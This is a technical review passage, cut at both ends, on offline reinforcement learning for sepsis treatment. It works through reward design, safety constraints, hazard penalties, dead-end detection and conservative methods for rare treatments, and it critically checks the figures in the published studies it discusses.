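| Arterial pressure, lactate | 17.2% |
| Oxygen, prothrombin time | 14.7% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA, arterial pressure, lactate | 14.1% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA, oxygen, prothrombin time | 13.9% |
| Arterial pressure, lactate, oxygen, prothrombin time | 11.3% |
| All six | 12.2% |
| Clinicians' actual treatment | 14.5% |

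Changing the reward moved the policy's estimated death rate by almost six percentage points, from well above the clinicians' rate to well below it. A reward based on arterial pressure and lactate, which doctors watch closely in septic shock, produced the worst policy when used alone and the best when combined with oxygen and clotting. That pattern is hard to explain medically. Fluids and vasopressors affect blood oxygen only indirectly, whereas a nurse can raise it within minutes by adjusting the ventilator. The policy may therefore be getting credit for improvements caused by other care.

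The estimates also rest on unusual data. Yu and Huang report that clinicians most often chose a high dose of both fluid and vasopressor, whereas Jia and colleagues found vasopressors in only 15% of steps from the same database. The learned policies gave about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than clinicians, which could mean less overtreatment or more untreated shock.

Even a well-fitted inferred reward reflects what doctors did, including their mistakes. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) learns the objective from clinical narratives instead. It compares the learned reward with survival, SOFA-lactate and early-warning-score rewards while keeping the algorithm and its settings the same, which is the right way to isolate the effect of a reward.

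### Clinician guidance for mild cases

Wu and colleagues kept a simple reward and used clinicians' decisions in the Q-learning target instead. For patients with a SOFA score below 5, the target uses the value of the treatment the doctor gave next rather than the one the network prefers. They reasoned that doctors treat mild sepsis reliably, while the best treatment for severe cases is still unclear.

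The policy recommended lower vasopressor doses than a standard network did, but higher doses than the clinicians gave. Its estimated survival was 97.81%, compared with 97.49% without the clinician guidance and 83.26% for the clinicians. The guidance therefore accounts for 0.3 points of the 14.5-point gain over the clinicians. The policy's estimated survival implies a 90-day mortality of about 2%, which is no more credible than the AI Clinician's estimate.

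The cut-off also limits how much the guidance can improve safety. Norepinephrine above 0.1 µg/kg/min alone scores 4 SOFA points, so a patient on such a dose with any other organ problem scores 5 or more. The network therefore learns from the doctors' next treatment mostly in patients on little or no vasopressor, and uses its own highest-rated treatment for nearly everyone whose dose could drop dangerously. Wu and colleagues list the reward, which covers only survival and SOFA, as a limitation and plan to design a better one with expert advice.

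### Learning which treatments to avoid

A terminal reward may still be good enough for the more modest goal of identifying treatments to avoid, rather than finding the best one. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* takes this approach by estimating how likely each treatment is to lead to a dead end, a state from which the patient will die whatever anyone does.

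It uses two decision processes with the same states, treatments and transitions, and no discounting. In the first, death scores −1 and everything else scores zero. The Q-value, Q_D, then lies between −1 and 0, and −Q_D is the lowest possible probability of death after this treatment, assuming that every later treatment is the best available. In the second process, recovery scores +1 and everything else zero, so Q_R is the highest possible probability of recovery. The researchers prove that a policy is secure, in their sense, if it never chooses a treatment with a probability above

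1 + Q_D(s, a)

If a treatment leaves at least an 80% chance of death, Q_D is −0.8 and the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time.

If every patient either recovers or dies, Q_R should equal 1 + Q_D, so in theory the second process adds nothing. In practice, both are neural network estimates with separate errors, and the researchers act only when the two agree. The reward is as coarse as before, but a developer can recognise a treatment with a high risk of death without ranking all 25 treatments correctly.

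The team trained the networks on MIMIC-III and tested them on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. They gave a state a red flag when the median over all 25 treatments was −0.25 or below for Q_D and 0.75 or below for Q_R. A red flag can therefore mean an estimated risk of death as low as 25%.

At 24 hours before death, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. At 48 hours, it classified 2.7% of these patients as being in a dead end, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. If the 48-hour rates apply to the whole test group, they represent about eight patients who died and five who survived. Persistent red flags were more informative, since 32.6% of the patients who died had one for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

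The researchers also followed 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors around their first flag. The two groups had looked alike until then. The estimated values began to drop 4 to 8 hours before the flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. At the same time, the networks rated other treatments as safer. The treatment may have contributed to the decline, or the doctors may have been responding to a decline that the recorded state did not yet reflect. The study can't separate these explanations, and no clinicians reviewed the flagged treatments.

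Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the average outcome with the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst tenth, and added a penalty against overestimated values. Their warnings came 10 hours earlier on average and detection rose by 20%, though some of this may reflect a more sensitive alarm. When the only outcomes are death and recovery, an exact model would give a treatment with a 10% risk of death the lowest possible score, because the worst tenth of its outcomes would all be deaths.

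Both versions learn only from deaths and recoveries. They could miss a sudden dose change that injures patients without killing them, unless the designer adds an explicit penalty for such hazards.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found evidence that the reward sometimes matters much less than all this suggests. They trained about 16,000 agents on simulated robot tasks. For many of the agents, they deliberately made the rewards wrong by setting them all to zero, drawing them at random, or reversing the sign of the true ones. In a task where a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, agents trained on wrong rewards often hopped better and stayed upright longer than the policy that had produced the data.

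Li and colleagues trace this to two conditions. The algorithm must be pessimistic, meaning that it treats any action or state the data don't cover as leading to a bad result. The data must also have a favourable bias. Recordings of the hopping robot stop when it falls, so the longest ones show the best hopping. A pessimistic agent tends to stay in situations the data cover, which here it can do only by not falling. The researchers prove that such an agent will rarely leave safe states, whatever the reward, if the data contain only safe states and some safe policy stays within them.

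The effect disappeared when either part of the data's bias was missing. In a running task where every recording had the same length, agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. When the data came from a mixture of policies, agents trained with wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained with the true one, because there were many ways to stay within the data and not all of them were good.

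Li and colleagues mention healthcare as a field where qualified people make the decisions and intervene to prevent disasters, which could create a favourable bias. Sepsis records partly support this, because doctors rarely made the largest vasopressor changes, so a policy that stayed close to common practice would rarely recommend them.

The records fit the conditions poorly in other respects. A robot's recording ends early because something went wrong, but a hospital record can end with death or discharge. In the cohort of Raghu and colleagues, survivors spent an average of 57.6 hours in intensive care and non-survivors 58.8, so longer records did not indicate better care. A designer could treat discharge as a safe state that lasts forever and death as a departure from the data, but this would effectively reward survival again.

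Hospital data also come from many doctors with different habits, like the mixed robot data for which a good reward was necessary. They include unsafe states, such as the untreated low blood pressure that Festor and colleagues often found. The early sepsis networks were not pessimistic either. Those that Raghu and colleagues and Jia and colleagues trained had no mechanism to keep their recommendations close to recorded treatments.

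Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine check. A sepsis team could train one policy on the intended reward and others on zero, random and reversed rewards, then count each policy's hazardous recommendations. If the counts were similar, the reward would be doing little to keep the policy safe, and adjusting its constants would be unlikely to help.

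## Training losses, safety penalties and constraints

When the reward does little to keep a policy safe, a designer can write the hazard as a rule and build it into training. Research on this approach uses "cost" in two senses. In the 2021 safety analysis, the cost function is the training loss, but in most later work it is a safety cost, c(s, a), a score for harm that the policy must keep below a limit.

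Lowering a network's training loss does not lower its policy's safety cost, or vice versa. If a network gives the top vasopressor dose a Q-value of 60 and the target is 60.1, the squared error is 0.01, however dangerous the dose is. A policy that never treats anyone has no safety cost for overdoses, but its network may still predict outcomes badly.

### Reward, loss or constraint

A safety rule can go into the reward, the loss or a constraint. A rule in the reward deducts points for each hazard. Q-learning passes the deduction back to earlier decisions. With γ = 0.99 and four-hour steps, a 30-point penalty at four o'clock can lower the estimated value of the noon treatment that led to it by up to 29.7 points.

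The designer must choose how large to make the deduction. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* scores survival +1 and death −1. Each step can also subtract up to 0.05 for a rise in glucose above 180 mg/dL, a common side effect of these steroids, or add up to 0.05 for a fall back toward that level. The largest penalty therefore equals a 2.5-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival, small enough that one step can't override the final outcome. But the cap creates the same loophole as the one on lactate, because a jump from 180 to 380 subtracts only 0.05 and a recovery over the next two steps adds 0.10.

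Adding a penalty to the loss, as Jia and colleagues did for dose changes, can make the network's Q-values less accurate. The network can reduce the penalty by giving a dangerous dose a lower Q-value than the records support. The resulting policy may be safer, but that Q-value no longer estimates future reward.

A constraint leaves the reward alone and sets a limit:

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ

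V_r(π) is the average total discounted reward under policy π, V_c(π) is the average total discounted safety cost, and κ is the limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives the usual offline version, which also limits how far the policy may depart from the clinician policy. A limit is easier to discuss with doctors than a deduction from the reward. An intensive care consultant can judge whether it is acceptable for 10% of patients to have a dangerous rise in blood pressure, but would struggle to judge whether such a rise should deduct 30 points.

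### How the multiplier trades reward against harm

The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to combine the reward and the cost in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ × (V_c(π) − κ)

Each unit of harm lowers L by the multiplier λ. Training adjusts the policy to maximise L. It also raises λ while the policy's harm is above the limit and lowers λ, but never below zero, while the harm is below the limit.

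Suppose clinicians can raise norepinephrine abruptly or gradually in a group of patients. The abrupt rise has a value of 60 and causes a dangerous surge in blood pressure in 30% of patients. The gradual rise has a value of 54 and causes a surge in 5%. The limit κ is 10%.

| λ | L for the abrupt rise | L for the gradual rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 54 |
| 10 | 58 | 54.5 |
| 24 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| 40 | 52 | 56 |

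The abrupt rise scores higher than the gradual one only if the penalty per surge is below 24. With rewards of ±100, a penalty of 24 makes one surge count as much as a 12-percentage-point fall in the chance of survival. The designer did not have to choose this penalty, because it follows from the limit.

The solution to this problem gives the abrupt rise to one patient in five and treats the rest gradually. The average risk is then 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, exactly the limit, and the value is 55.2, compared with 54 from treating everyone gradually. Because the limit applies to the average, the policy can meet it while exposing a fifth of patients to a 30% risk. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* contrasts limits on the average with a stricter kind of constraint, which requires every individual state to be safe.

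In practice, constraints are often implemented as penalties in the reward. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the original reward, the safety cost, the limit and the current multiplier into a new reward, then optimizes it with an ordinary offline algorithm. Training adjusts the multiplier, so the penalty's weight doesn't have to be set by hand.

In a test on MIMIC-III, *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) uses implicit Q-learning and limits the average cost per step to 0.10. It assigns a cost of 1 to any treatment that breaks rules based on the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline, such as a high vasopressor dose before adequate fluids. The test suggests that limiting the cost this way can work, at least for the rules it covers.

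| Policy | Steps that break the rules | Value by FQE |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 7.9% | 0.528 |
| Basic state, no constraint | 18.2% | 0.591 |
| Basic state, constraint | 7.8% | 0.582 |
| Richer state, no constraint | 13.1% | 0.679 |
| Richer state, constraint | 5.3% | 0.662 |

The constraint cut violations by more than half and slightly lowered the estimated value. A richer state that accounts for missing measurements achieved about half that reduction without a constraint. Some of the penalised treatments may be good care, since doctors still disagree about how early to start vasopressors.

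### Thirty points for each hazardous decision

Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician with a reward that deducted 30 points wherever a doctor in the training records had made one of four decisions they had defined as hazardous. They found by trial and error that it took a deduction of this size to change the policy. On the AI Clinician's original reward scale of ±100, 30 points equals a 15-percentage-point difference in the chance of survival.

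The rule needs exact thresholds. MAP in the table is mean arterial pressure and CVP is central venous pressure, both in mmHg.

| Patient's condition | Hazardous treatment | Decision points with this condition | Doctors' hazardous decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| MAP above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
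| MAP at most 55, CVP at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
| MAP at least 75, CVP at least 15, fluid surplus above 10 litres | Fluid above 240 mL an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

They then counted how often each policy would have made any of these decisions at the 984,269 decision points in the training data.

| Policy | Hazardous decisions | Share | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% | 0 |
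| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% | 99.5 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% | 90 |

Festor and colleagues describe the retrained policy as 12% less likely than doctors to make a hazardous decision, but more than half of that difference existed before they changed the reward. The penalty reduced the original policy's hazardous decisions by 1,150, or 5.7%, which is about one fewer for every 860 decision points. The clinicians' total is also uncertain, because the four counts in the first table add up to 22,489, which is 1,000 more than the published total. Some decisions meet two definitions and should count only once, which would make the total lower than the sum, but a difference of exactly 1,000 may be an addition error.

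This is a small effect for such a large penalty, possibly because the AI Clinician recommends the same treatment to everyone in a cluster, and the retrained version probably does too. If a fifth of the patients in a cluster have a MAP below 55, the average penalty for leaving the cluster untreated is 6 points instead of 30, which may not be enough to change the recommendation. A bigger penalty would change it for every patient in the cluster, including the four fifths who may not need the drug.

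The retrained policy recommended low vasopressor doses more often. Festor and colleagues suggest that it was correcting untreated low blood pressure, which may be true. But any dose above zero removes a patient from the first row of the table, so even a token dose for someone with a blood pressure of 45 counts as a success. The counts therefore don't show whether the recommended doses were adequate or just large enough to avoid the penalty.

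The estimated values are too implausible to support the paper's conclusion that the penalty improved safety without substantially harming performance. On a ±100 scale without discounting, a value of 99.5 means that one in 400 patients died, and the clinicians' value of zero means that half of their patients died. Festor and colleagues did not assess patient outcomes after hazardous or safe decisions, because off-policy evaluation is difficult.

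The lack of an agreed threshold for low blood pressure also weakens the penalty. Leaving a patient untreated at 56 mmHg incurs no penalty, although the usual target is about 65. The penalty also counts some deliberate choices as mistakes. Doctors may raise the blood pressure of a patient with bleeding around the brain on purpose, and the records probably include some dying patients whose low pressure they chose not to treat. The four decisions also leave out hazards that the researchers say a finished system should cover, such as giving fluids rapidly to a patient with heart failure.

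### A guard around the recorded data

A list of hazards can't cover every strange treatment that an algorithm might find. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, therefore combine a safety cost with a guard, a classifier that marks combinations of state and treatment the records do not support. The guard estimates how densely the recorded data cover each combination and rejects those below a cut-off. If g(s, a) is 1 for a rejected combination and 0 for any other, the problem becomes

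maximise V_r(π) subject to V_g(π) ≤ κ_g and V_c(π) ≤ κ for each safety cost

The safeguard covers states as well as treatments because a series of ordinary doses can lead to a state that the patient records don't contain. For example, a normal amount of fluid, repeated at every step, can give a simulated patient more fluid in total than any recorded patient received, and predictions about that patient are then guesswork.

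Yan and colleagues tested the method on 18,923 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, using 4-hour steps and continuous doses instead of 25 dose levels. The reward at each step was 1 divided by the SOFA score. The safety costs applied when blood oxygen saturation fell below 92% or urine output fell below 0.5 mL per kilogram an hour. They trained the policy in a simulator that predicted each next state from the most similar recorded cases.

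#### The guarantees

The paper offers two main guarantees. First, if the guard has learned its region correctly with probability 1 − δ, and the constraint keeps the chance of leaving that region below β, the patient stays within supported states and treatments for a set number of steps with probability at least 1 − δ − β. Second, if training uses slightly tighter limits than the real ones, the policy is safe and close to the best possible with probability at least 1 − 2β − 4δ. This lower bound is 70% when β and δ are both 5%.

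These results need a lot of data. The printed bound on the guard's chance of error is exp(−2N²(α_c − α)), where N is the number of recorded combinations and α_c − α is a safety margin on the share of them that fall outside the region. The appendix instead derives exp(−2N(α_c − α)²). With a margin of 0.01 and the allowed chance of error, δ, set at 5%, the printed bound requires 13 combinations and the derived one about 15,000. The proof also assumes that a region of smaller volume lies inside a larger one, which isn't true in general.

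The second guarantee depends on how well the simulator predicts the next state. Its error bound contains the term

√(log(1/δ) / (N × h²ⁿ⁺ᵐ))

where n is the number of state features, m the number of drugs, and h the width over which the estimate smooths the data. With 13 features and two drugs the exponent is 28. If h is 0.5 and δ is 5%, reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 80 billion recorded steps, and the cohort has fewer than 400,000. The guarantee is therefore a statement about unlimited data and gives no useful assurance for this policy. The experiments also used a simpler guard and a different transition model from those in the proofs.

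#### The estimated results

Yan and colleagues trained versions with and without each safeguard, which makes it possible to see what each one contributes.

| Policy | Agreement with doctors' doses | Average fluid change between steps | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 0.65 litres | 6.32% |
| No safeguard | almost none | 167 litres | undefined |
| Physiological limits only | almost none | 49 litres | undefined |
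| Guard only | 57.1% | 0.99 litres | 2.32% |
| Guard and physiological limits | 54.9% | 0.65 litres | 1.38% |

The version with physiological limits alone changed the fluid dose by an average of 49 litres from one 4-hour step to the next, which would kill any patient. Yet in the simulator it reduced the share of states with low oxygen or low urine output compared with standard care. No recorded patient had received anything like those volumes, so the simulator had no data from which to predict the harm. This policy also had the highest score for "appropriate intensification", which measures how often a policy increases treatment when oxygen or urine output is low. Increasing treatment raises this score even when too much fluid in the lungs is causing the low oxygen.

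Most of the improvement came from the guard. Adding the physiological limits lowered estimated mortality further and made fluid doses steadier, but it reduced low-urine states by 19.6%, barely more than the 19.0% with the guard alone.

The full method's estimated mortality is 78% lower than the clinicians', and its total reward is 51% higher. The mortality figure is no more credible than the AI Clinician's, because the same kind of nearest-case simulator was used to train and evaluate the policy. If the policy learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator during training, that flaw would also raise its test score.

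A more basic problem is that the state omits blood pressure, lactate and the previous vasopressor dose. Yan and colleagues selected measurements that change over time and correlate with SOFA, which gave 13 features, including urine output, oxygen levels and total fluid received. The policy therefore doses a blood pressure drug without using blood pressure as an input. The guard doesn't use it either. If doctors often gave high doses to patients with certain values of these 13 features because their pressure was low, the guard will also accept a high dose for a patient with similar values whose pressure is 100. All four of Festor and colleagues' hazards depend on blood pressure, so nobody could add them to this model as safety costs without first adding blood pressure to the state.

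### Constraints inferred from clinicians

A designer can try to infer the rules from what doctors avoid instead of writing them by hand. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) uses this approach to address excessive doses and abrupt changes, which it attributes to policies that overlook common-sense constraints.

The method infers safety costs from doctors' behaviour. Suppose a policy trained on the reward alone would give the top vasopressor dose to 30% of patients in some condition, and doctors gave it to 1%. If doctors were pursuing the same reward, they must have had another reason to avoid that dose, so the algorithm assigns it a high safety cost in that condition. It then retrains the policy with the new cost and repeats the comparison. The method uses the patient's history as well as the current state, which matters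 for abrupt changes, and it uses a learned model to simulate unsafe sequences that the records lack.

Inferring a safety constraint from doctors' decisions works only if the doctors act optimally under that constraint. In Festor and colleagues' data, doctors left more than half of the lowest blood pressures untreated. Nothing in such records would lead an algorithm to give that decision a high cost, even where it was a mistake. The algorithm would also tend to penalise treatments that doctors avoid out of habit, even ones that would help.

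Some work described as safe has no safety cost. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Tu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses conservative Q-learning, which deliberately underestimates the value of treatments that are rare in the data, and adds intermediate rewards based on APACHE II, a severity score. It reports better performance and more robust safety on MIMIC-III. The method should discourage the extreme recommendations it was designed to avoid, but there is no particular reason to expect it to discourage a common mistake such as leaving low blood pressure untreated.

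### When a rule creates another hazard

A rule against one harm can make another more likely, because the policy selects the treatment with the best expected reward among those still allowed. A strict limit on high vasopressor doses, for example, could leave patients in severe shock undertreated.

The minimum urine output that Yan and colleagues set could instead push a policy towards fluid overload, the last row of Festor and colleagues' table, because giving fluids is the obvious way to raise urine output in Yan and colleagues' model. Festor and colleagues note that doctors commonly give large volumes of fluid when urine output is low, although this may be harmful and may not help the kidneys. The oxygen limit may partly counteract this risk, since fluid in the lungs lowers oxygen, but a change in ventilator settings, which the policy doesn't control, can hide that effect.

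Faults in measurements also affect the rules that use them. Festor and colleagues call central venous pressure a poor proxy for how much fluid is in a patient's body, but used it because the database had nothing better. Averaging can also keep a rule from applying. If a patient's blood pressure is 45 mmHg for half an hour but the 4-hour average is 55 or higher, a rule about pressures below 55 won't apply.

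Designers can also enforce a rule after training by checking each recommendation before a doctor sees it. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Zhang and Mi, 2026) combines constrained training with such a filter. A filter can enforce a rule in every case, which a limit on the average can't, but it still needs a safe treatment to substitute. For a patient with low blood pressure and an overloaded circulation, a filter can easily block more fluid, but the vasopressor dose that should replace it has to come from the same records used for training.

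## Treatments that the data rarely or never show

A designer can add rules that exclude some treatments, but the policy still ranks the rest by Q-value. These values are least reliable for treatments that few recorded patients received, and choosing the highest one favours treatments whose values are too high by chance.

### How the maximum favours poorly tested treatments

Suppose a state has two possible treatments, and 80% of patients survive with either. If survival earns a reward of 100 and death earns −100, with no discounting, both treatments have a true Q-value of 60. Doctors gave the first treatment to 400 recorded patients and the second to four. The estimate for the first has a standard error of 4 points, so it will be close to 60. The estimate for the second has a standard error of 40, and there is a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that all four patients survived, in which case the estimate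 is 100.

If all four survived, the policy chooses the rare treatment. If any of them died, the rare treatment's estimate is 50 or less and the policy almost always chooses the common one. Errors therefore affect the policy mainly when they make the rare treatment look better than it is. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two averages about 0.41 × 100 + 0.59 × 60 = 76. With five rare treatments, each given to four patients, there is a 93% chance that at least one has no deaths.

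Q-learning then carries the error back to earlier decisions. Suppose the patient reaches this state at noon after receiving fluid at eight o'clock. With γ = 0.99, the correct target for the fluid is 0.99 × 60 = 59.4, but a noon Q-value of 100 raises it to 99. Norepinephrine at eight would have led to a state truly worth 70, so its target is 69.3. The policy therefore gives fluid, although norepinephrine is the better choice. The error remains even if thousands of patients received each treatment at eight o'clock, because it comes from the data on four patients at noon.

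A neural network can make the same mistake about a treatment that no patient received, because it produces a Q-value for every treatment. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls this extrapolation error. The researchers trained two agents on identical data from a simulated hopping robot. One agent controlled the robot while it learned, and the other learned only from the first agent's records. The second did worse in every trial. An agent that controls the robot will try an overrated action, get a poor result and lower its estimate, but an agent that learns only from records can't test its estimates this way.

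In another test, the offline agent learned from an expert's data but soon switched from the expert's actions to others whose value it overestimated. Records of excellent care alone would therefore not prevent the problem.

### Excluding treatments that doctors rarely chose

One remedy is to remove rare treatments from the choice. Fujimoto and colleagues introduced this approach as batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), for continuous actions such as the force on a robot's joint. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, adapted it to a fixed list of actions, which suits the 25-dose grid. A second network, G, learns to predict what the doctors would do. The policy may choose treatment a in state s only if

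G(a | s) / max G(a′ | s) > τ

The denominator is the probability of the doctors' most common treatment in that state. If τ is 0, nearly every treatment passes and the method is ordinary Q-learning. As τ approaches 1, only the most common treatment passes and the method becomes imitation.

In the example, the ratio for the rare treatment is 4/400, or 0.01, so a τ of 0.3 excludes it. The maximum in the Q-learning target also leaves it out under the same rule, so the eight o'clock fluid gets its correct target of 59.4. Killian and colleagues used this version of BCQ to learn policies from their encoders' summaries.

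The 2019 paper tested BCQ on Atari games, using 10 million recorded steps from a partly trained player. Several existing methods did worse than that player. BCQ matched or beat it, even when the player made no deliberate random moves, but the researchers describe the result as similar to robust imitation.

The rule's main weakness is that it uses a treatment's share of the records, not the number of patients who received it. If a state contains only eight recorded patients, four on each of two treatments, both treatments pass easily, even though each estimate has a standard error of 40 points. Severely ill patients are likely to be in such sparse states.

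### Lowering the values of rare treatments

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leaves every treatment available but changes the training loss:

L = α × (E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_D[Q(s, a)]) + ½ × E_D[(target − Q(s, a))²]

E_D is the average over recorded treatments, and E_μ is the average over a mix of treatments, μ, that favours those with high Q-values. The first term lowers the Q-values of treatments that are more common in μ than in the records and raises the others. The second term is the usual squared error, which keeps the Q-values of recorded treatments near their targets. It doesn't cover treatments with no records, so nothing offsets the first term's lowering of their Q-values.

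For a table of Q-values, setting the slope of this loss to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α × (μ(a | s) / π_D(a | s) − 1)

where π_D is the treatment's share of the records in that state. If μ weights the two treatments in the example equally and α is 1, the rare treatment's value falls from 100 to 50.5 and the common one's rises from 60 to 60.5. The policy now chooses the common treatment.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a large enough α keeps the policy's estimated value from exceeding its true value. This guarantee covers the policy's average value in a state, so individual Q-values can still be too high. It also doesn't make the chosen treatment safe, because a treatment can be poor even when its value isn't overestimated.

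Like BCQ, CQL depends on each treatment's share of the patients, not on how many received it. If the records contained 40,000 patients on the common treatment and 400 on the rare one, the deduction would still be 49.5 points, although 400 patients are enough for a reliable estimate. Kumar and colleagues note that the α needed for their guarantee shrinks as data accumulate, but a designer normally sets one α for all states, even when the number of patients differs greatly between them.

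### Familiar treatments, unfamiliar patients

Both methods are applied to one decision at a time. Suppose doctors choose a certain fluid dose 20% of the time at every step, and their most common choice 50% of the time. The ratio of the two is 0.4, so the dose passes a BCQ threshold of 0.3. If the doctors' choices were independent, only one patient in about 15,600 would receive that dose six times in a row. A database of 18,000 patients would contain about one such case, but a policy could still recommend the sequence for every patient.

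Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training looks up Q-values only in recorded states, but the finished policy may lead patients into others. The original BCQ partly addressed this problem by training two Q-networks and favouring the lower estimate, which penalizes unfamiliar states. The version for fixed lists of actions dropped this feature.

Yan and colleagues tested CQL with and without their guard against unsupported states and treatments. In their simulator, CQL alone led many patients into states outside the recorded range, and the guard largely prevented this. The guard also raised agreement with doctors' doses from 78.9% to 90.9%. It reduced the average fluid change between steps from 0.54 to 0.15 litres, compared with 0.65 for the doctors, so the guarded policy may adjust too little when a patient's condition changes. Estimated mortality was slightly higher with the guard, at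 5.5% instead of 4.9%, but the lower estimate is less reliable because the simulator is least accurate in the unfamiliar states that the unguarded policy reached.

### When the common treatment is too weak

Penalizing rare treatments works best when the common treatments are good. In simulated walking and running tasks, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL's performance fell as the share of random actions in the data rose. Medical records contain few random actions, but they can contain many cases of undertreatment.

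*Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) used records of 1,302,461 clinic visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. At each visit the doctor had 13 options, such as raising a dose or starting a particular class of drug. Doctors left treatment unchanged at 64% of visits and chose the rarest option at 0.01%. Even when HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over recent months, was above the 7% target, they left treatment unchanged about half the time. Some of these decisions were probably right, since doctors often accept higher glucose in frail patients, but the researchers suspect that short consultations and limited expertise also contributed.

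They tried to make CQL less conservative by lowering α from 1 to 0.1 and, separately, by resampling the training records by treatment. For the resampling, they removed records of common treatments, copied records of rare ones, or gave all 13 treatments equal numbers of records. Resampling leaves the recorded results of each treatment unchanged but raises the rare treatments' share of the data, which reduces CQL's deduction for them.

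The table shows averages over three random splits of the patients. The reward was +1 for reaching the HbA1c target, −2 for severe low blood glucose, and −4 for complications or death. The age rule forbids starting a sulphonylurea, a drug that can cause low blood glucose, in patients over 70.

| Policy | Agreement with doctors | Treatment stepped up when HbA1c was above 7% | Breaks the age rule | WIS |
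|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 40.3% | 1.9% | −6.7 |
| Standard Q-network | 1.5% | 97.5% | 6.9% | −3.1 |
| CQL, α = 1 | 62.5% | 37.8% | 1.3% | 3.7 |
| CQL, α = 0.1 | 50.7% | 57.5% | 1.6% | 5.5 |
| CQL, fewer common records | 43.6% | 73.5% | 4.6% | 5.1 |
| CQL, more rare records | 61.5% | 40.8% | 1.8% | 4.1 |
| CQL, equal records | 41.3% | 76.1% | 6.9% | 5.7 |

With α at 1, CQL stepped up treatment slightly less often than the doctors did, so it had learned their inertia. Equalizing the records doubled how often it did so and gave the highest WIS estimate, 5.7, but the policy then broke the age rule as often as the standard network did. Lowering α to 0.1 gave an estimate of 5.5 with far fewer violations. The difference between the two estimates is negligible, because many of the WIS estimates varied by a point or more between splits.

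Nambiar and colleagues could block forbidden drugs afterwards by choosing the permitted treatment with the highest Q-value. This ensures that the recommendations follow the written rules, but the extra violations suggest that resampling may also have increased errors that no rule covers.

Copying records makes a rare treatment look common without adding any information about it. In the two-treatment example, equal shares would reduce the deduction to zero and restore the estimate of 100 from four patients. The rarest diabetes treatment had about 130 visits in the dataset, and equalizing the shares multiplied its share by up to 776. Resampling is therefore safer for a treatment that is rare as a percentage but has thousands of records.

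The sepsis test used 18,923 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. The most common of the 25 treatments was the lowest level of both fluid and vasopressor. On a scale where survival scores 1 and death −1, equal sampling raised the WIS estimate from 0.175 to 0.210, and lowering α to 0.1 gave 0.203. Standard deviations between splits ranged from 0.018 to 0.075, so the improvement could be due to chance. If discounting is ignored, the doctors' score of 0.095 would mean that about 45% of patients died, a far higher mortality than in other cohorts from this database.

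Resampling also made the policy recommend the highest doses of both drugs more often. This could correct undertreatment or cause overdoses, and Nambiar and colleagues leave clinical review of these recommendations to future work.

### Penalizing distance from the records

Shares need some way to group similar patients, or a network to do it implicitly. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, uses distance instead. For each recorded step, the method finds the ten most similar combinations of state and treatment and averages their distances. It then changes the reward to

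r_geo = r − λ × max(0, U)

Here U measures how far that average lies above a cut-off, and λ, which grows with U, sets the penalty's strength. Wanjari sets the cut-off so that the penalty applies to all but the closest 30% of recorded steps, then trains with implicit Q-learning, which calculates its targets only from recorded treatments.

The method is fast because it calculates penalties in advance, but it does so only for steps in the records. It therefore penalizes unusual care that doctors gave but has no separate penalty for treatments they never gave. A patient with rare measurements is also far from other patients whatever the treatment, so the penalty can be large even for the right dose.

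Wanjari compared this version with ordinary implicit Q-learning on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III.

| Measure | Ordinary | With distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with doctors, all steps | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement with doctors, last few steps | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Agreement on extreme treatments | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Average deviation from doctors' vasopressor dose | 0.496 | 0.572 |
| Q-value of the policy's choice minus that of the doctor's | −0.017 | +0.014 |

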